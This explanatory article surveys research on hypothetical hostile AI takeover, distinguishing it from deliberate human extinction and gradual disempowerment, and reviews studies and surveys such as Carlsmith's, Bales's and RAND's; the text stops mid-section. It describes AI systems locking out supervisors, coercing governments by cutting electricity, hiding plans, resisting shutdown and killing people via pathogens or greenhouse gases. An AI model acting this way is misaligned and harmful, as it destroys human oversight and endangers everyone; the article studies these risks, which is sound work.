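# Hostile AI takeover: how it differs from deliberate human extinction, and whether people could regain control

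## What is a hostile AI takeover?

A hostile AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize effectively all power over civilisation against humanity's will. The term refers to who holds power afterwards, regardless of how many people survive, and a takeover could in principle kill nobody.

Suppose that some decades from now, AI systems run the power grids, ports, banks and chip factories, and command most of the armed drones. Over one winter, they lock out the engineers and officers who supervise them. Shops stay stocked, people keep their homes, and parliaments still decide about schools and road repairs. But when one government orders a data centre to shut down, the systems cut off its capital's electricity until it withdraws the order. Every later attempt ends the same way. Nobody has died, but people no longer have any say over what the systems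 build, how much of the planet they use for it, or how long the arrangement lasts.

The worry that machines could take over is older than computers. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces it to works such as Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863). Alan Turing raised it again in the early years of computing, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gathered these ideas and many later ones in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

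*Superintelligence*, the title of Bostrom's book, has become the standard word for an AI far more capable than people in nearly every kind of intellectual work, but a takeover doesn't require one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower threshold, which is that systems outperform the best humans in some of the fields that confer real power, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, hacking or persuasion. A takeover could also involve more than one AI. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* refers to "an AI or set of AIs" trying to take over the world. A proof that nobody could control a superintelligence would therefore not apply to every takeover scenario.

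### Power, takeover and loss of control

Carlsmith defines power, roughly, as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Money counts, since a hospital and a drug cartel can both use it, and so do computing hardware and energy supplies. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adopts this definition but shows that it supports weaker conclusions than people tend to assume. Power in this sense is power *to* do things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing any. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and influential, while the cured patients can also do more than before. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, one side's gain is the other side's loss. An argument that goes straight from "AI systems will become powerful" to "people will become powerless"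 confuses the two meanings. A takeover requires both that AIs gain power and that humanity loses it, and the loss has to be argued for separately.

Bales defines a takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses a stricter definition, in which misaligned AIs end up seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. The AIs must be going egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other human group may be controlling them. Greenblatt doesn't count it as a takeover if the AIs got their power by paying people or trading with them and largely kept their side of the deals, or if digital successors of humanity, such as computer emulations of human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

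The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines a related term, loss of control. In the executive summary and glossary, it means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The chapter on loss of control instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

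The chapter and the summary set different conditions. If people could stop the AIs only by switching off most of the world's power stations for a year, they would have a clear path to regaining control, but taking it would do terrible harm. That case meets the chapter's condition but not the summary's. If a remedy that would do little harm exists but nobody has found it yet, the case meets only the summary's condition. The summary's phrase, "no clear path", is more useful for anyone asking whether people might recover, because it describes what they know at the time.

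People can also lose control of AI without a takeover. A rogue AI is one that runs outside its operators' authority and resists attempts to stop it. If it has copied itself on to servers all over the world and nobody can remove it, it is out of control, but it has not taken over if it has little money and no weapons. Redwood Research's definition also rules out takeover if AI-run firms bought up the world's land and factories at fair prices and honoured every contract, however little that left for people to decide. Bales's definition excludes this outcome less clearly, because he allows that AI systems might use economic levers and social manipulation to gain power over people without force.

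Neither definition requires a takeover to be permanent. If people overthrew an AI regime after ten years, its rise would still count as a takeover, so whether people could regain control is an empirical question.

Writers in the field use these terms more loosely than the distinctions above suggest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) introduces AI takeover as the risk of losing control to AI systems themselves, which makes "takeover" and "loss of control" nearly synonymous. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject often fail to explain what control is. Bengio and colleagues do define it in their glossary, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve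 them. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. On their account, AI could make people lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining what they lost, whereas in a takeover the power passes to the AIs.

### Three kinds of disempowerment

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of influence over its own future. Bales divides it into three forms, which can occur separately.

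Domination is illegitimate power over people. Plenty of power over others is harmless. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. An AI system would dominate people if it forced them to work on its projects, or policed them so closely that they could never build a rival to it. On a view Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, an AI that could do this would dominate people even if it never did.

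Bales doubts that AI systems would necessarily dominate people actively once they were strong enough. A weak system could not impose its rule, while a very strong one might have no reason to, with little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. Domination is most likely between these extremes, in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, but that zone may not exist. Even within it, an AI might gain more from trade than from force, since people under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

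Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives: to get food and shelter, form social connections and do things they find meaningful. An AI could incapacitate people without giving them orders or overseeing them, by taking farmland, energy and metals for its own purposes. The Goldilocks argument gives no reason to think this is unlikely, because an AI might take resources from people it neither needs nor fears.

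In disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and AI systems make those decisions instead. Bales gives a deliberately mild example in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galactic civilisation in which humans have no voice. Some would not call that disempowerment. Bales leaves the question somewhat open, arguing that the choice of word depends partly on how bad one thinks the outcome is.

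The people in the invented case above suffer the first and third of these losses but mostly avoid the second. They still have food and homes, but the AIs coerce their governments and make every major decision without them.

According to Bales, how far any of this would go depends on whether some AI systems have "broadly-scoped" goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more resources, while one that aims only to advise on a single stock purchase within the next minute has no use for vast resources. Broadly-scoped goals make large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement much more plausible. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such goals, and finds the existing arguments for the most radical outcomes speculative.

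### Hostility without malice

"Hostile" means roughly what it means in business, where a hostile bidder buys a company over its board's objections but need not dislike any of the directors. In a hostile AI takeover, AIs act against human interests and overcome human resistance. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. A strategically capable AI that sought power would be working to defeat the people who wanted to stop it, a relationship Carlsmith calls adversarial.

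A hostile takeover doesn't require an AI to hate people. "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you", wrote Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, in a line that Bales quotes; it has another use for the atoms in your body. Yudkowsky's version is extreme, and Bales notes that it rests on disputable assumptions about how insatiable an AI would be. That an AI would want to kill people is a further assumption, which belongs to a different scenario.

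The argument does require misalignment, which means that an AI's goals conflict with what its developers intended. Carlsmith uses the word for unintended behaviour that results specifically from problems with a system's objectives. Bengio and colleagues extend it to conflicts with the intentions of users or society, and describe an experiment that shows how it can arise by accident. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but was not the one the researchers intended.

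That agent showed nothing like ill will, and nothing was at stake. The worry is that a far more capable system could pursue a mistaken goal just as competently in the real world. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong one would have a reason to acquire them and to treat anyone who tried to correct it as an obstacle. The coin experiment supports the claim that training can instil the wrong goal, but it offers no evidence that the resulting system would hunger for power. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

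### Human power grabs and gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power to other people who use AI. If a general seized a state with obedient AI systems, most citizens might find the result as bad as rule by machines, but it would be a coup rather than an AI takeover because a human would decide what happens next. Redwood Research's definition excludes such cases by requiring that no human group control the AIs. In Bales's terms, even the whims of a single dictator are a form of human influence over civilisation, so humanity as a species would keep some influence even if everyone except the dictator had lost theirs.

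The two dangers call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents them as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. If a sufficiently powerful AGI is misaligned, it may disempower humanity. If it faithfully serves the people who control it, they gain an unprecedented concentration of power. Better alignment reduces the first danger but does not by itself reduce the second.

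Human coups give some idea of what a fast takeover might look like. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of September 1973 as a precedent. Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 per cent six months earlier, but the president could do little once the armed forces defected. People planned and executed every part of that coup, but the paper suggests that a misaligned AI might one day orchestrate something similar by coordinating events remotely. The case illustrates well how little an electoral mandate counts against an army, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could manage the same thing, since the Chilean officers already had troops who obeyed them.

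A human plot could also turn into an AI takeover. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody might deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. This would become an AI takeover if the system then seized power and stopped obeying that person too.

In gradual disempowerment, the other neighbouring scenario, people hand over decisions one at a time because AI systems seem cheaper or better at making them, and nobody seizes power. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily grant AIs more and more power until the AIs control the future. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), following work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains that as people become less central to running society's main systems, they lose the means of keeping those systems in line with human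 values. The process could start well before any AI works alone. Teams of humans and AI assistants might outcompete people who work unaided, and if what the teams produce departs from what people value, economically and culturally important work will too. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of outcome passive loss of control, and reserve "active" for cases in which AI systems themselves undermine human control.

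Consent is a better test than speed for telling a takeover from a drift, in which people give control to AIs, often for sensible reasons at each step. In a takeover, the AIs take control that people are trying to keep. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) sorts the literature by speed, and places Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith among those who expect a sudden seizure. But Carlsmith explicitly puts less weight than others on a very rapid escalation in AI capabilities, and a series of seizures spread over years would still be a takeover.

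Drift and seizure can both end in permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, whether the cause was a catastrophe or slow institutional change. Letting an AI do a job that people used to do does not meet that standard. Drift can also make seizure easier. Bales lists, among the claims supporting the case for takeover, that people will first voluntarily hand AI systems a great deal of power. In the invented case, people had already put the AIs in charge of running the grids and commanding the drones before the winter in which the AIs locked the engineers out.

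## How does a takeover differ from an AI deliberately killing everyone?

An AI takeover and human extinction can each happen without the other. In the hypothetical winter lockout, AI systems take power and everyone survives. Suppose instead that one of those systems had killed everyone by spreading a disease, then stopped running a few months later because nobody was left to repair the power stations. That would be an extinction but not a takeover, because no human or machine would hold power.

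The AI's goal, who holds power at the end, and who is still alive are three separate facts, and knowing one doesn't settle the other two. People often confuse a takeover with deliberate extinction because in the most familiar story, the machines win and then everyone dies.

| Case | What the AI aims at | Who holds power afterwards | Who is alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with people kept alive | Some other goal, for which power is useful | AI systems | Nearly everyone |
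| Takeover with deaths as a side effect | Some other goal, which uses up land, energy or clean air that people need | AI systems | Anything from most people to nobody |
| Killing as a means to win or keep power | Power, with people as an obstacle | AI systems | Those who pose no threat, or nobody |
| Killing as the AI's goal | The death of every human being | AI systems if they can run without people, otherwise nobody | Nobody, if the AI succeeds |
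| People using AI to kill everyone | Whatever its operators tell it to do | The operators, for as long as they live | Nobody, or a few survivors |
| Gradual loss of influence with no hostile act | The ordinary tasks people gave it | AI systems, more and more | Everyone, at least at first |

An AI could kill people deliberately either as a means or as a goal. An AI that kills to secure its power has less reason to continue once the survivors can't threaten it, but one whose goal is extinction still has a reason to look for them, even in remote places.

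### Why neither outcome entails the other

Bales argues that disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, makes extinction more likely because it removes a safeguard. At present, people who care whether humanity survives make many of the important decisions. A government that wanted to cover its farmland with solar panels would have to answer to voters who need the food grown there. After a takeover, AI systems would make those decisions, and Bales's working assumption is that they would have no concern for human flourishing.

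Losing that safeguard doesn't make death certain. An AI with no concern for human welfare might still keep people alive because it found them useful. But Bales points out that if AI systems became so competent that human labour was worthless to them, they would lose one incentive to avoid harming people. His argument shows that a takeover would raise the risk of extinction, but not by how much, so any estimate of the odds of survival must be based on something else.

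Extinction would plausibly bring disenfranchisement, since dead people can't make decisions. But Bales stops short of saying that extinction entails disenfranchisement, because humanity might leave behind a plan that AI systems carried out after the last person had died. In a sense, people would then still be directing civilisation. People could also lose power without AIs gaining it. In the plague case, humanity loses all its influence, but the machines stop running and so never rule.

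Human extinction would end human influence almost by definition, but showing that a takeover would lead to extinction requires explaining what the AIs in power would do and why it would kill people.

### Three permanent endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds a third outcome, collapse, and defines all three as permanent. In human extinction, no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive, but they have permanently lost the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose their influence for good, though they may be healthy and prosperous. These outcomes can overlap, but none implies another. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be an extinction if anyone survived, and a population that could no longer have children would not be extinct until its last member died.

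A takeover is permanent disempowerment only if people could never realistically reverse it. Evidence about the seizure alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about the future.

The paper also shows how an estimate of the total risk can leave out takeovers in which nobody dies. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, E the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints, and Q the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. Then:

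P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, to take invented figures, that the catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and that humanity would then have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding every endpoint. The first term is then 2 per cent. The second term covers permanent outcomes that occur without the catastrophe. The paper's example is gradual disempowerment, but a bloodless, irreversible seizure of power would also count. Anyone who treats 2 per cent as the total risk is assuming that neither can happen.

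Multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome can give the wrong chance of avoiding both. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding extinction and a 60 per cent chance of avoiding a permanent loss of influence. Multiplying gives 54 per cent. But if extinction always brings a permanent loss of influence, the 40 per cent chance of losing influence already includes extinction, so the chance of avoiding both is 60 per cent.

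### What deliberate extinction would take

Humanity is not extinct if even one community survives, but AI systems may still have taken over. If AI systems held the power grids, the chip factories and the armed forces, a few thousand people on remote islands would still be alive and able to have children, but they would not stop the AI systems from ruling the world. Takeover isn't always easier than extinction, though. Spreading a disease might take less skill than running a country, so an AI might be able to kill a great many people without being able to govern any.

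*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, examines whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. It doesn't count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarised the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

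They then looked at three ways an AI might try to kill everyone. Nuclear weapons would most likely not be enough, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Disease was a plausible extinction threat, though a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to get to communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, since people could move as far as the poles. Far more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if an AI had a few hundred megatons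 of them made without being stopped.

Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need for any of this:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed.

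The team concluded that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four. They also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

A takeover has fewer requirements than deliberate extinction. The AIs in the lockout don't aim to cause extinction, and they may still need human crews to repair the cables and staff the mines. They do control important physical systems, and they presumably concealed their plans until winter. So evidence that AI systems will depend on human labour for decades would count heavily against deliberate extinction but much less against takeover, because AIs could rule people while depending on their work.

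The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, made a similar point a month after the study came out. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it argued that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone they mean to rule. Its example is the Dutch surrender of 1940. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of 9 million gave up, or roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. That ratio understates the deaths because it leaves out people killed in the days of fighting before the raid. The Dutch were also surrendering to an army that had already invaded and could plainly bomb more cities, and an AI would need some comparable threat. But the example shows that taking control can involve far fewer deaths than extinction.

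The Observatory also argued that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. One reader objected that this changed the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only methods that could kill everyone. The answer was that an established ruler could order some of its subjects to kill the rest, or have them build weapons under a false pretext, and would be in no hurry. That answer has some force against the RAND study, in which isolated communities are safe largely because the AI has to reach them while society is falling apart. A regime with centuries to spare would not face that pressure. It would still need a motive, though, and being able to kill its subjects easily would not give it one.

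### Two ways of sorting catastrophes

RAND's requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective also leaves out unintended deaths. Vermeer says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of missiles and engineered diseases, but it doesn't follow that AI systems could kill everyone only on purpose.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, mainly by intent. They first ask whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI intended it. That gives five categories, only one of which involves an AI that intends to kill.

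In their unintentional scenario, robots that people like gain legal rights, join the workforce and run for office, until humans are a minority of both consumers and voters. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops. Some people revolt, and the machines kill them as pests, but most of the rest starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy. Nobody set out to kill humanity or seized power at any identifiable moment. Humans gradually lose influence until nearly everyone is dead, which is the path from disenfranchisement to extinction that Bales describes in the abstract.

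"Almost all" is a looser standard than RAND's. Critch and Tsimerman would call the result of the pathogen that spares 800,000 people an omnicide, but Vermeer's team would not call it an extinction. Critch and Tsimerman also place any scenario that fits several categories in the first one it fits, and the AI category comes last. If an AI provoked a war between two states in order to kill everyone, and the states' own intent to kill played a part, the result would count as omnicide by states. The number of scenarios in each category therefore doesn't measure how often AI would be to blame.

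Critch and Tsimerman use a decision tree, while Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* uses a grid. One axis is how powerful the AI is, from today's narrow systems to one that already rules the Earth. The other is whose action or mistake causes the disaster, such as a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company gambling on an untested product, the AI itself, or several parties in an arms race. The paper counts only extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. A takeover can therefore appear in the grid as a stage in an AI's development, but the lockout, in which civilisation carries on, would not count as a catastrophe.

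The grid does show that an AI could kill people before a takeover, as a means to one, or after one. A narrow AI might wipe people out through a wrong command to a robot army, long before any machine could rule. A somewhat stronger one might kill people in order to dominate the world. The "paperclip maximiser", an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would kill people after the takeover, when nobody could stop it. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs achieve global power. If they are right, people who survived the struggle would already have lived through the most dangerous period. The Observatory's reply to RAND puts more weight on the unlimited time after the takeover.

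Neither scheme covers every case in the table above. Critch and Tsimerman consider who intended to kill, but not who rules afterwards. Turchin and Denkenberger say more about the AI's power, but leave out outcomes in which people and their civilisation survive.

### How surveys merge the two

Some writers use "extinction" as a label for both outcomes. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three camps and call one the "extinction doctrine". Its adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, leading either to extinction or to permanent disempowerment, so the label also covers someone who expects everyone to survive under machine rule.

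The best-known survey of AI researchers has the same problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Some respondents received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or time limit they mentioned.

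| What respondents had to estimate | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

We can infer little about extinction from a median of 5 per cent, because each answer combines the chance of extinction with the chance of disempowerment that leaves survivors. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and rules out disempowerment with survivors will answer 5 per cent, and so will a researcher who gives extinction a 0.1 per cent chance and disempowerment with survivors a 4.9 per cent chance. Each answer sets an upper limit on the respondent's estimate for extinction, but no lower limit above zero.

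The answers also don't fit together as probabilities. An inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely from that cause than from all AI causes combined. Yet the researchers asked about control gave a median twice as high. The same happened in the 2022 survey, where the medians were also 5 and 10 per cent. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently influenced the answers. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such effects and cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked the question.

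People who repeat these figures often leave out disempowerment. Even Grace and colleagues put the results under a heading about human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the mean of 14.4 per cent as "extinction risk within 100 years", although it warns on the same page that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. It also lists personal estimates ranging from 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but some of it may come from people answering different questions.

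Researchers were still using the merged wording in 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted it for an audience at Harvard, adding the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The event was a talk by Nate Soares based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so their initial answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The rise is also hard to interpret, because Soares argued that everyone would die, but a listener persuaded only that people would lose power would also have given a higher estimate.

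In November 2026, Kauk put the question about AI advances, word for word, to 241 AI language models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the human researchers. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements, since they probably echo published surveys and other human writing. He also had the models choose the most likely cause, and 88 per cent of their answers were loss of control over AI. This distinguishes between causes, but it doesn't show whether a model's 10 per cent refers to people being killed or to people losing power.

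*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, with no time limit in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are personal opinions about different periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. None is paired with an estimate for takeover, so we can't tell how much of the danger each researcher thinks people might survive.

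Forecasters have also estimated the chance of less extreme harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 70 per cent. An extinction would meet that threshold, but so would a single bad industrial accident, so the figures are almost no help in estimating the chance of either extinction or takeover.

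An earlier project by the same institute came closer to separating the outcomes. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were concerned about it. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. The institute also asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, namely a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. The medians for this question were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group. But the question still covered only population and well-being, so a takeover of the whole world would not have counted if it caused no major fall in population and people said they were reasonably content.

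## How could an AI take power from people, and how close are present systems?

The usual case for expecting a takeover is an argument in five steps:

1. People build capable AI systems that make plans and carry them out in pursuit of goals.
2. Some of these systems have goals that nobody intended.
3. Power helps with most goals, including the unintended ones.
4. Some of the systems therefore try to gain power and keep it.
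5. They succeed, and people lose control of civilisation.

Carlsmith introduces the idea with a comparison between species. People decide what happens to chimpanzees, and the usual explanation is that people are more intelligent, since they are not stronger. If that is right, people should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but far from airtight, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

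*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024) presents a deductive argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. It has four premises. The first is that building AI capable of this will be practically possible by then. The second is that somebody will build it, because of incentives and failures of coordination. The third is that some of it will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many groups might build powerful AI. The fourth is that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so serves a wide range of goals. The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four are true at only 41 per cent.

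In April 2021, Carlsmith quantified such doubts using an argument with six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last premise concerns existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

| Premise | Chance, if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
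| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, together doing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
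| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Multiplying the six probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, gives about 5.1 per cent. Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. The fifth premise requires permanent disempowerment, so a takeover that people later reversed would not count.

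A reader who now considers the table's first two premises settled, but keeps Carlsmith's original figures for the rest, gets a total of 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent. That is almost double the 2021 figure, even though the reader hasn't changed their mind about how hard alignment is or whether AIs would win.

### Would anyone build such systems?

Developers have a commercial reason to build AI that pursues goals, because it can carry out a long, complicated task without someone directing each step. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) add that goal pursuit might emerge during training even if nobody designed it in. They cite Eric Drexler for the opposing view that people can and should build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. He may be right that this is possible, but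 the argument requires only that some developers build AI with goals.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. In two of them, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because scientific barriers prevent it or because people ban the research it would require.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will improve itself in an accelerating cycle until it far surpasses people. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and that a shortage of any one input can hold back the whole process. This is a serious objection to any scenario in which an AI becomes unstoppable within weeks. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on how quickly powerful AI systems arrive.

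A ban would have to overcome rivalry between companies and between states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe an American belief that the United States is already racing China, but judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the belief may be partly creating the rivalry, and a ban or slowdown is less hopeless than talk of a race suggests.

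### Would the systems have the wrong goals?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so as to score better next time. The system learns to do whatever earns the score, which may not be what the developers wanted. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system meant to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for points collected during the race, and it learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely, instead of winning.

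Sceptics reply that people design AI systems, can regulate them, and would lose a lot of money by causing a catastrophe. Bales and colleagues accept this in principle. But good intentions are of limited use if developers can't foresee the misbehaviour, and a system could behave well throughout development and become dangerous only once it is in use.

Müller and Cannon raise a more philosophical objection in a 2021 paper that Bales and colleagues discuss. They accept what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that a system could be extremely good at achieving its goals whatever those goals were. But they argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence that let it reflect on its own goals. They think such an AI would seek rational and ethical coherence, and so might abandon a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have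 threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

In the third survival story in *AI Survival Stories*, extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. People could survive and still suffer a takeover, because an AI whose goals include keeping everyone alive might also aim to be in charge.

### Would they seek power?

An AI whose only goal was to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers. Bales and colleagues use this example to explain the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that certain subgoals help with many different final goals. The subgoals usually proposed are acquiring resources, improving oneself and avoiding shutdown.

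An AI might pursue some of these subgoals and not others. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several proposed subgoals and found that some plausibly help with most goals while others don't.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove the general idea mathematically in 2021. They showed that in certain simplified decision problems, for most of the goals an agent could have, the best policy tends to keep more options open, and an agent that lets someone switch it off has very few options. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. An agent can keep its own options open without taking away other people's. A result about most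 possible goals is also weak evidence about the few that training actually produces.

The informal argument has the same gap. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whom Bales and colleagues cite, points out that human intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain the goals of future systems. Power may help with most goals but not with the ones AIs end up having, especially if those are narrow and short-term. Concluding that a system will seek power because power is useful therefore requires evidence about actual systems.

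### What could give AIs the upper hand?

Bales concludes in his earlier paper on disempowerment that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AIs to gain extreme power. An AI that made a fortune on the stock market would have gained power in Carlsmith's sense, but people would still govern themselves. Several advantages together might give AIs much more power than that.

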